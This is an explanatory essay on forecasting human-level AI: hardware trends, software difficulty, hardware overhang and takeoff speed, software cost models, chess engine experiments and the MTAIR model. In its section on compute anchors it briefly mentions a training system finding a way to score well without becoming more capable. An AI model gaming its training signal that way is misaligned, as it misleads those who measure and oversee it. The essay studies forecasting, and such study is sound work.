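# Modelling how hard human-level AI software will be to build

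## Hardware, software and the gap in forecasts of human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental work people do for a living. Nobody knows how much research designing such a system will take, which accounts for much of the spread in forecasts of its arrival. A 2013 overview by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a 2009 conversation in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't be built, but that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him. Their estimates differed by a factor of thirty or more, even though they agreed about what physics allows.

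The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. "Human-level AI" means the same thing here. Such a system could take over a bookkeeper's work one month and learn a travel agent's the next.

Hardware is the physical equipment that does the computing, and software is everything else that makes an AI system better: algorithms, data, training methods and the code around the model. In a phone's dictation feature, the chip is hardware, while the recognition method and the recordings used to train it are software. The software cost is the research labour, experiments and time that engineers spent to reach a working method, including work on dead ends. It excludes the computing bill for the final training run. A marginal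 improvement is the next small gain from a system's current level, such as an update that gets one more word in every hundred right. A marginal intelligence improvement is the next small gain in a system's general ability.

Hardware and software can both contribute greatly to the same result. MIRI cites an example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000.

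### The hardware argument

Hardware is the easier half to forecast, because the computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades (the trend that people loosely call Moore's law). Several well-known predictions of human-level AI start from that trend. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduce them to a short argument:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap.
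2. Once that much processing power is cheap, researchers will probably develop human-level software within two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do the same job. By his estimate, a retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so at the same ratio, matching it takes 100 million MIPS. Extending the trend in computer prices, Moravec expected machines of that power to be cheap in the 2020s.

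A large error in the estimate could have little effect on the forecast. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson (1998), estimated 10 billion MIPS from the wiring of the cortex, a hundred times more. But if the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec assumed in that exchange, a hundredfold error moves the date by only about seven years.

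The two decades for software have no such calculation behind them. In his replies to Hanson, for example, Moravec sketched a model with 1,000 researchers whose computers start at 100 MIPS, a millionth of what human performance requires. Closing that gap takes twenty doublings, so at one doubling a year full AI arrives in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of the researchers and spending the savings on faster machines for the rest could bring that forward to year 17, provided the remaining 125 people can make the necessary discoveries by then. The model calculates every date from the hardware and includes the discoveries only as a condition.

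Hanson answered that a complete model would need the number of trial-and-error steps, the cost of each, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. A production function would be even better, in this case an equation that gives the rate of successful trials from the speed of the machines and the number of people. He joked that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop work immediately and hire millions of them on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The joke points to a gap in the hardware argument, which gives no basis for judging whether that plan is foolish.

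### Doubts about the software

Moravec had evidence that better hardware improves AI, since chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all advanced as researchers got faster computers. Hanson objected that many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had, and a faster processor would not necessarily help with those. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress.

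John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, took the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In the mid-1980s, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. Several supercomputers had passed that figure by the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. This is weaker evidence against Moravec than it seems, because nobody had given those machines to robotics researchers and he had by then raised his estimate tenfold.

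The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, forecast greater-than-human intelligence from the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. But he expected many false starts in devising the software, so that success would come only with hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. When he returned to the essay in 2003, he kept the dates. He thought the strongest argument against the prospect was that people might have the necessary hardware but never learn to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises at most with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under such a law, each doubling of hardware effectiveness would add at most a fixed amount to software effectiveness, so exponential growth in computing would yield at most linear progress.

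In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He defined human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which differs from MTAIR's definition.

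Hanson wrote in *Robot Econ Primer* that "AI takes software, not just hardware," and he tried to measure the pace of software progress directly. In 2012 he asked researchers with twenty years' experience how far their subfields had come toward human ability in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that the first few said 5–10 percent of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

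The extrapolation assumes a constant rate of progress, and the evidence is against that assumption. Hanson's later respondents gave estimates of progress toward human level that ranged from under 1 percent in robotic grasping to 20 percent in natural language processing, and two specialists said that machines had reached human level at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of rules) two decades earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, 44 percent of Hanson's respondents thought progress was accelerating, as did 67 percent in a larger expert survey in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that by 2024 AI agents could beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, although people still gained more from extra time. Progress of 5 percent every twenty years is unlikely to have produced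 such agents.

Hardware and software can also partly stand in for each other. In the board game Go, a weak algorithm on a great deal of hardware can compete with a strong algorithm on much less. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) uses this example to show that human-level AI might need far more computing than a brain, or far less. Matching the brain's computing power is therefore a rough guide to when hardware will be sufficient, because that date also depends on how good the software is.

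### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

The difficulty of the software affects both when human-level AI arrives and how fast events move afterwards. The usual worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. People would have time to notice trouble and respond during a slow passage, but almost none during a fast one.

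Shulman and Sandberg connected this speed to how hard the software is to build. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), considers two cases. In the first, the software is easy to build, so someone builds human-level AI about as soon as any project can afford the hardware to run it, perhaps on one of the world's largest computers. Little computing power is left for more copies, so at first the AI workforce can grow only as fast as new hardware arrives.

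If software is hard to build, perhaps because the key ideas have to come one after another, hardware will keep getting cheaper for years after it is powerful enough for a human-level system. When the software arrives, its owners can run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concluded that a late transition would be sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

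If the computing that a given budget buys doubles every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after a project could first afford to run one copy, the same budget will run about a thousand copies. After forty years it will run about a million. The standard name for this surplus is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where there is already enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. However, *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that researchers use the phrase to mean several different things, and advises people to avoid it or define it whenever they use it.

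The conclusion depends on how much intelligence the surplus hardware would add. Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it can use. Under Vinge's logarithmic law, a thousandfold surplus would add only about ten equal steps of intelligence, one for each doubling, so a late transition could still be smooth. But if Sandberg's assumption is roughly right, pessimism about software is no reason to worry less about safety. If a breakthrough came after decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared, with strong incentives to be first and little time to make the systems controllable.

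### If training takes the spare hardware

Shulman and Sandberg compared the hardware in existence with the hardware needed to run a human-level system. Modern AI models must also be trained, which takes vastly more computing than running one copy. A hardware surplus may therefore never build up, because developers may keep training larger models until they have used all the hardware available. Recent growth rates lend this some support. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's total stock of computing grows about 2.2 times a year, though leading labs may still expand their training runs fivefold a year. If both rates held, training runs that began at a twentieth of the stock would need all of it within four years.

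The problem with the objection is that once training ends, the machines used for it are free to run the trained system, and a larger training run leaves more machines available. The number of copies they can run is the total computation used in training, divided by the length of the run and by the computation one copy uses each second. If one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which is Moravec's figure for the brain, and training takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations over 10<sup>7</sup> seconds (about four months), the training hardware can then run a million copies. devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) gives the same order of magnitude for an AI built like today's language models, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also expects millions of copies as soon as a powerful system exists.

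So heavy training needs give no reason to expect a late transition to be gentle. They also weaken the other half of Shulman and Sandberg's contrast, that scarce hardware would hold back an early human-level AI. If its makers trained it at the limit of what they could afford, it too would start with enough hardware to run a vast number of copies.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the view that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it can do so dramatically. On this view, weaker systems give people years of warning regardless of how much unused hardware exists, although the early acceleration could take place inside laboratories where outsiders would not see it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software gains feed back quickly because developers can use an improved system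 for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years because it requires factories and construction. The abruptness of the transition would then depend more on how much research each further improvement takes than on unused hardware.

In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lab that slows down or pauses reaches every later level of capability with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. That delay is deliberate, but a delay caused by a hard software problem would have a similar effect for as long as computing power kept growing.

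### What to enter for software

A forecaster who wants a date, or a view of how sudden the change will be, therefore needs an estimate to put where the hardware argument has "two decades". A single number is hard to defend. MIRI's overview found no software trend as dependable over several decades as Moore's law, with the possible exception of computer chess. Its author declined to be 70 percent confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. That position implies a probability distribution with at least 30 percent of its weight beyond 30 years and at least 30 percent within 100, which rules out confident forecasts on both sides but allows many others. This distribution covers calendar years, whereas Hanson's missing production function concerned people, machines and trials. Forecasters still have to decide what number or distribution to use for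 the software work, in which of those units, and on what evidence.

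## Why the difficulty of AI software is hard to estimate

Companies routinely estimate the cost of new software. One of the best-known methods is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the engineer Barry Boehm developed from records of past projects. It works well for similar projects, but human-level AI is unlike them, and AI forecasters lack much of the information COCOMO needs.

### What an ordinary estimate needs

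The basic formula is:

effort = a × size<sup>b</sup>

Effort is in staff-months (one person working for one month), size is in thousands of lines of code, and a and b are constants fitted to past projects. In an example from Rochester Institute of Technology course notes, a is 2.4 and b is 1.05 for small projects of a familiar kind, so a program of 7,500 lines takes 2.4 × 7.5<sup>1.05</sup>, or about 20 staff-months. Another formula converts that effort into a schedule of about eight months, which means a team of two or three people.

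For large, innovative projects under severe constraints, a rises to 3.6 and b to 1.20. Doubling the size of such a project multiplies the effort by about 2.3. According to the University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, effort grows faster than size mainly because people in larger teams spend more of their time communicating and larger systems have more parts that must work together.

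The calculation depends on the software's size. Engineers can estimate the size of a business application by counting the screens, reports and files the customer wants, though the manual still gives an uncertainty of a factor of four in either direction at the earliest stage. Nobody can make that count for human-level AI, because nobody knows what its parts will be. If the exponent b is 1.20, a size estimate that is a hundred times too small gives an effort estimate about 250 times too small.

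A line count would also omit much of the work, including the data and training runs that modern AI systems depend on, and would be a poor guide to how many designs researchers will try and abandon. COCOMO II adds discarded code to the size, so a project that delivers 100,000 instructions and throws away 20,000 counts as 120,000. But in research the discarded work may be most of the total, and nobody knows the proportion in advance.

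### Overruns on specified projects

Estimates can go badly wrong even when the customer knows what to ask for. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. For the 4,677 projects with a usable ratio of actual to estimated cost, the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8. The highest ratio came from a project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

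A few extreme cases pull the mean up. In an *Author's clarification* (2023), the same team counted 1,870 projects that went over budget and 495, about 11 percent of the sample, that cost more than twice the estimate. Among those 495, the ratio of cost to estimate follows a power law, so overruns become rarer quite slowly as they get larger. The team's fit gives a project in this group a (x/2)<sup>−1.3</sup> chance of costing more than x times its estimate, so about one in eight should cost more than ten times the estimate. A distribution of this shape has a mean but no finite variance, so a standard deviation can't be used to judge how wrong an estimate might be.

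The true record is probably worse, because the sample leaves out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme cases arise when trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it, and a simulated system of 300 components produced a similar pattern. AI research differs enough from corporate IT that the exact exponent is unlikely to carry over, but work with no specification is unlikely to have more predictable costs. A forecast of the software cost should allow for errors of a factor of ten or more.

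### An unknown finishing point

In *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, Boehm, Clark and colleagues (1995) acknowledge that the original version of COCOMO suited software built to a specification. They also describe seven projects that built the same cost-estimating program from vague instructions, which asked for a "friendly user interface" and left each team to interpret that. The sizes and costs of the seven products are among the data behind the factor-of-four uncertainty.

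The definition of HLMI includes tasks that a machine can quickly learn to do, but does not specify how quickly or how reliably. A system that needs a week of training to take over a travel agent's work may require much less research than one that needs an hour. Engineers who know exactly what a payroll program must do usually know roughly how to write it, but even if AI researchers agreed on every test that a human-level system must pass, they might still not know how to build one.

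### No agreed unit of progress

A forecaster might try to avoid the design question by measuring how fast software is improving and how far it has to go. That requires a unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer even in chess, where progress is unusually easy to measure. Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players and programs by their results against one another. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compares versions of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The 2021 version was 631 Elo points stronger in the developers' own tests of one version against another, but only 379 points stronger on a rating list that covers many programs.

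The older version gained 189 points from the faster computers of 2021. Hardware therefore accounts for 30 percent of the progress by the developers' measure and 50 percent by the public list. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. All these figures are for the same eight years of work on one program.

General intelligence has no equivalent of a chess rating, and choosing a scale for it is itself a problem. Researchers who study language models often measure software progress by how much less computing is needed each year to reach a given result. Their estimates of this reduction range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

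### Discovery and engineering

Much software work consists of applying known methods, and past projects are a reasonable guide to how long that takes. They are a worse guide to how long it takes to find a new method. COCOMO II makes some allowance for novelty by raising the exponent b for unprecedented projects that need new algorithms. In the manual's illustration, the worst rating for familiarity adds 0.05 to b, which raises the estimated effort for a project of 100,000 lines by about 26 percent. But this adjustment assumes that the team can finish the project, and a team that lacks an essential idea may never finish, whatever its budget.

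Measurements of past progress also tend to miss discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that, by 2019, it took 44 times less computing to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that made a large advance in image recognition in 2012. But that measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made. OpenAI notes that when researchers first create a capability, they may have reduced the computing it requires from "totally infeasible" to merely high. A steady trend in efficiency after a discovery is therefore poor evidence of how long the next discovery will take.

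### Work that more people cannot speed up

Even if we knew that human-level AI would take another 10,000 researcher-years, we could not work out when it would arrive. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg argued that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not achieve more than 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. The necessary inventions are rare, and researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If he is right, Hanson's joke plan of hiring millions of researchers at the last moment would fail.

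Ordinary software has a milder form of the same limit. For a 200,000-line program of a familiar kind, COCOMO estimates 626 staff-months of effort and a schedule of 29 months, which implies about 22 people. This does not mean that 626 people could finish the program in a month.

Experiments in AI research take time because training a model involves long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. As *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological…* explains, a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster technology to shorten any one of them. It also cannot try every combination of settings at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> combinations even if each parameter could take only two values.

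It is unclear how far automated researchers could get around these limits. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to hold back progress even if AI supplied abundant research labour. But they thought that better experimental design and smaller tests could yield more information from the same computing power, and that overall progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

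*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with the same total computing power as a real AI laboratory but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects that company to make far less progress should also expect a large workforce of very fast AI researchers to make far more. The argument applies to delays caused by the speed of human thought, but faster thinking does not shorten a training run. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much research time is spent thinking and how much waiting for results.

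### Methods that pay off only at scale

How much a software idea helps also depends on the hardware available. Before 2017, many language programs used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. Researchers then introduced the Transformer, which can process all the words of a passage together during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both designs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated by extrapolation that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale developers used in 2017.

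The Transformer's advantage therefore has no single value, and researchers who tested it only on small machines would have underrated it. Other ideas fail as models grow. Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good only at small scale. Epoch AI also suggests that training in step-by-step reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very important for later models. Researchers may have to pay for large experiments to learn which ideas work, and those experiments are part of the software cost.

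This dependence on scale helps in judging an observation Sandberg made in 2010. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He concluded that the real obstacle was probably a shortage of algorithmic inventions, which arrived one at a time and not much faster than before.

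At the time, this was good evidence that cheap hardware would not automatically produce human-level software, but weaker evidence for Sandberg's explanation. Under Vinge's logarithmic law, a billionfold increase (about thirty doublings) would have brought at most thirty modest steps. Even modest steps could matter a great deal. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) describes a scenario in which each doubling adds 20 IQ points, and notes that a system 20 points above the smartest human might solve scientific problems that thousands of people had failed to solve. It was also possible that some methods already worked in principle but needed more computing power than anyone had yet given them.

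Events since 2010 favour that last possibility. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train AI models grew roughly ten-millionfold in about a decade. That figure reflects larger budgets as well as better chips, so it is not directly comparable with Sandberg's. Over the same period neural networks, which researchers had studied for decades, became able to hold conversations, solve competition mathematics problems and beat experts at short research-engineering tasks. Growth in computing has now brought a radical improvement. But Sandberg's argument about inventions still partly holds, because the Transformer was an invention, and more hardware would not have made the LSTM as efficient.

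### Old and new programs on old and new machines

One way to separate the two influences is to change them one at a time. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of research projects, proposes solving a 1980s problem with modern methods on a 1980s computer, and then trying the old methods on a modern computer. AI Impacts guessed that each project would take about 2,000 hours, and suggested that students could stand in for the earlier researchers if their education was "incomplete in the right ways."

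Using existing records takes less effort. In Go, for example, one can measure how much a particular program gains from extra hardware, then estimate how much of the long-term improvement came from faster machines. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) examined areas including chess and Go, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts warns in *Trends in algorithmic progress* that these figures predate most of the recent progress in machine learning.

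Chess programs make the full experiment practical. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke restricted Stockfish 8 to the computing power of a 1997 home computer and found that it played at about 3,000 Elo. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the same year. By hippke's estimate, Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a personal computer from 1994, so better software could have reached champion level without a supercomputer.

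The reverse test used Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. At first Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, which made it impossible to say how much weaker it was. hippke then rented a larger machine and ran 1,911 games, in which Rebel drew 18 and won none, which was enough for a rough rating.

| Program | Rating on a 1990s PC | Rating on modern hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
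| Stockfish 8 | about 3,000 | about 3,400 |

Moving from a 1990s computer to modern hardware raised Rebel's rating by 274 points and Stockfish's by about 400, even though Stockfish started on the faster of the two older machines. Stockfish, the newer program, apparently makes better use of extra computing, so the estimated contribution of hardware depends on which program is tested. The comparison is only approximate because the ratings come from different lists and playing conditions.

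Rebel on its original hardware was 1,215 points weaker than Stockfish 13 on a 2020 computer. Rebel gained 274 points from the newer hardware, or 23 percent of that gap, and hippke attributed the other 77 percent to software. Measuring in computing power gives a more even split. The newer hardware was about 200 times faster, and Stockfish 13 could match Rebel with about 1/800 of the computing power. That is 7.6 doublings for hardware and 9.6 for software, so software's share is 56 percent.

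Hardware's share also depends on the period. It falls from about half over ten years to less than a quarter over twenty-five, because each further doubling of computing adds fewer Elo points. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* recommends matching the old machine's memory, choosing whichever modern program runs best on small computers, and checking the results against a third program. These precautions would make the ratings more reliable, but hardware's share would still depend on the unit and the period.

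Chess is also a favourable case, with fixed rules and a clear winner. AI Impacts cautions that performance in other fields may depend heavily on training data or the kind of hardware, in which case hardware and software would not trade off at a stable rate. Stockfish's developers also had modern computers to test their ideas on, so programmers in 1994 might not have been able to write the program even though their machines could have run it.

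Even a perfect version of the experiment would measure only how much the better software helped. It would not count the years of work, failed ideas and test games that went into Stockfish, and a forecast of the effort needed to build software depends on those numbers. The experiment also can't yet be run for human-level AI, because nobody has a finished program to run on an older machine.

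## How the MTAIR model ties software to the ease of small improvements

The MTAIR team estimated indirectly how hard the software for human-level AI would be to build. They asked whether small improvements in intelligence are easy or hard near human level, and used the answer wherever they had no better way to judge the software's difficulty.

The MTAIR project grew out of a 2019 diagram in which two AI safety researchers, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, mapped the main disagreements about AI risk. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led a team of sixteen, many of them volunteers, who wanted to turn that kind of diagram into a model that could take probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a preliminary version, which the team explained over eight posts. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022.

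### Paths, hardware and software

The model is a network of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the human brain has a simple design. Others are quantities, such as the price of computing in a given year. An arrow means that the answer at one node changes the probabilities at another, whether or not the first causes the second.

MTAIR includes six named paths to HLMI and a seventh category for methods nobody has thought of yet. A path succeeds in the first year that has both enough hardware and the right software for it, and HLMI arrives when the earliest path succeeds:

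date of HLMI = the earliest, across all paths, of the later of (hardware date, software date)

If the hardware for one path is ready in 2030 and the software in 2045, that path succeeds in 2045. If another path succeeds in 2040, HLMI arrives in 2040.

This rule introduces two biases. Suppose two paths would both succeed in 2060, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late, independently of the other. The earlier estimate will be 2050 three times out of four, so the forecast will average 2055. Taking the later of two dates, as the rule does with hardware and software, makes the forecast too late on average. The team pointed out both biases but corrected neither, because they did not know which was larger.

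The most important node for software is whether marginal intelligence improvements are difficult around human level. A statistical classifier sets its probability from evidence about evolution, brains and the history of AI. This "difficulty node" affects nearly every path in different ways.

### Two paths with no model of the software

Hybrid statistical-symbolic AI combines methods that learn from data with explicit rules and logic. For example, a neural network might read a contract while a rule-based program works out what the contract requires. MTAIR estimates the hardware requirement by adjusting its deep learning estimate up or down. The team wrote that they were not sure how best to model the software and invited suggestions. In the meantime, they assumed that success is more likely if marginal intelligence improvements are easy, and less likely if the "bitter lesson" is true.

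The bitter lesson comes from a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had eventually beaten methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of a problem. In computer chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves overtook programs that contained more human chess knowledge. Anyone who accepts this lesson has reason to doubt hybrids, because people usually write the symbolic part by hand.

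But MTAIR also counts the bitter lesson as evidence that marginal improvements are easy, since the lesson suggests more computing power will keep producing gains. Accepting it therefore directly lowers the chance of a successful hybrid but raises that chance through the difficulty node. The net effect depends on which link is stronger, and the team's description gives no numbers for either.

One reader objected that symbolic methods need not be handmade. A program could build its own network of symbols and probabilities from a mass of raw data, which would be consistent with the bitter lesson. Another participant agreed, and added that the lesson favours whichever method makes better use of extra computing, even if people designed parts of it by hand. If they are right, MTAIR should penalise a hybrid for the amount of handmade knowledge in it, whether or not that knowledge is symbolic.

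The cognitive-science approach relies on findings about how people think and how children learn, probably in combination with deep learning. Its hardware estimate starts from the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The team again said they did not know how to model the software and asked for ideas. They assumed that easier marginal improvements make success more likely. They gave particular weight to evidence from the brain, because researchers could copy the key features of a simple brain more easily than those of a complicated one.

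A reader questioned how much cognitive science this path needs. A trained neural network is far more complicated than the program that trains it, and an adult mind may likewise be far more complicated than the brain's learning rules. If so, much of what psychologists know about adults would describe what a brain has learned, while AI researchers would need only the rules it learns by.

Neither path includes a number of researchers, a budget for experiments or an allowance for failed designs. The model can therefore raise or lower the estimated probability of success, but it cannot estimate what the software would cost.

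### Training environments

Evolutionary methods produce many candidate programs, keep the best and vary them over many generations. Deep learning, in MTAIR's sense, trains large neural networks from an almost blank start by making many small adjustments. Both need a suitable training environment, meaning the tasks, data or simulated world from which a system learns. For the evolutionary path, how hard the software is to build depends largely on whether anyone can create such an environment.

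*Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts the easy paths hypothesis, that many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence, with the hard paths hypothesis, that such environments are rare. Ngo pictured training as a walk downhill across a landscape where lower ground means better performance. If the hard paths hypothesis is true, most walks end in a shallow valley, which represents a system that does its own task well but little else.

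Ngo favoured hard paths, because chess, Go and StarCraft all demand advanced skills but training on them had not produced general intelligence. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* also proposes a test, which is to ask whether researchers given learning algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train them on. If they would not, environments are likely to be a bottleneck.

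The games are good evidence that a difficult task can leave a system narrow, but weaker evidence about the effects of broader training material. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text, showed considerable generality in 2020. Ngo agreed that this was evidence that environments matter less than he had thought.

In MTAIR, the difficulty node affects the hard paths hypothesis in several ways. If improvements are hard, it is more likely that evolution passed through a "hard step", a change so improbable that most planets with simple animals never produce a technological species. Human existence can't rule this out, because observers like us would arise only on planets that passed the step. Hard improvements also make it more likely that an intelligent system must learn through a body, real or simulated. Apart from these two effects, the team thought that harder improvements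 make any particular environment less likely to be good enough. For example, a system might need a carefully ordered series of lessons.

*AI-GAs* (2019) proposes overcoming a shortage of environments by having algorithms generate them. It argues that discovering general principles for creating good environments may be easier than building a complete curriculum by hand, although the method might need orders of magnitude more computing power than was then available. If this works, the hard paths hypothesis could be true without making the software especially expensive, because computing power would replace much of the research labour.

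### Compute estimates that depend on software difficulty

For deep learning, the difficulty node also changes the hardware requirement. MTAIR combines five estimates, called "anchors", of the computing needed to train a human-level system. Four are adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra. One anchor starts from a single human lifetime of learning and another from the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems. If marginal improvements are easy, the model gives more weight to the lower anchors.

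When small improvements are hard to make, training is also more likely to get stuck, perhaps because a system finds a way to score well without becoming more capable. MTAIR then increases the evolutionary anchor to allow for this. Better algorithms reduce the total, and by default the model extrapolates that reduction from past trends.

On this path, the model does not cleanly separate the hardware estimate from the software estimate, so a forecaster who changes only the difficulty node will also change the estimate of how much hardware deep learning needs.

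### Why the team could break down brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. MTAIR requires the emulation to behave like a human, but not like the particular person whose brain was scanned. The team compared this to weather simulation, where producing realistic weather is much easier than forecasting next week's weather.

The MTAIR model divides the work of building brain emulation software into three parts. Engineers must scan the brain in enough detail, neuroscientists must learn how its components process information, and someone must model a body and its surroundings. A very detailed scan might need nanotechnology. The neuroscience would lag behind the scanners because researchers would still have to use them to run slow physical experiments.

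That lag depends partly on "side channels", unexpected ways for parts of the brain to influence one another. Evolution tends to use whatever mechanisms are available, however untidy, which suggests that there are many. But a brain has to process signals reliably, which should favour cleaner connections. If there are many side channels, researchers will need longer to find them, and may have to understand how the whole brain works before they can check that each part of their model is right.

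This breakdown was probably possible because a working brain already exists. Engineers can list the steps for copying it without knowing why it is intelligent, much as they can estimate the work of building a business application from its screens and reports. No one has a finished hybrid system to copy, so researchers could list the ideas they think it needs but could not tell whether the list was complete.

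Breaking emulation into parts makes the estimate easier to check, since an expert on microscopes can judge the scanning without an opinion about intelligence. The estimate is still not precise, because someone has to estimate a date for every part. Emulation also depends partly on the difficulty node. If neuroscientists need a high-level understanding of the brain, MTAIR uses success on the cognitive-science path as a stand-in for that understanding, and that success depends on the difficulty node.

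Neuromorphic AI lies between these approaches. It would use realistic neurons or other low-level parts of the brain without assembling them into a humanlike mind. If it is a step on the way to emulation, MTAIR assumes that the neuroscience it needs will arrive somewhat sooner than the neuroscience for emulation. That is less likely if the brain is so intricate that any large change makes it work worse. The difficulty node affects the probability that the brain is this intricate.

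To account for methods that nobody has proposed yet, the team counted about six proposed paths in the 65 years since 1956, which implies roughly a 9 percent chance of a new one each year. They suggested giving each new path the average of the other paths' chances of success, perhaps after a 20-year delay. The difficulty node would then affect even these methods.

### Switching the node from easy to hard

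The table follows a single change through the model. The last four rows come from *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the MTAIR post on what happens around and after the arrival of HLMI.

| Estimate | Change when improvements are hard |
|---|---|
| Hybrid software | Less likely to succeed |
| Cognitive-science software | Less likely to succeed |
| Hard step in evolution | More likely, which can raise the computing needed to evolve intelligence |
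| Need for a body | More likely, which leaves engineers less room to simplify a simulation |
| Hard paths hypothesis | More likely, so suitable environments for evolution and deep learning arrive later |
| Deep learning getting stuck | More likely, which raises its computing needs |
| Weights on the compute anchors | Shift upwards, so deep learning and hybrids need more hardware |
| Neuromorphic AI | Less likely to be a step towards emulation |
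| Brain emulation | Later, if it needs a high-level understanding of the brain |
| Untried methods | Less likely to succeed, if they take the average of the other paths |
| Date of HLMI | Later |
| Breakthroughs still needed | More, with each one a smaller step |
| Sudden jump in ability around HLMI | Less likely |
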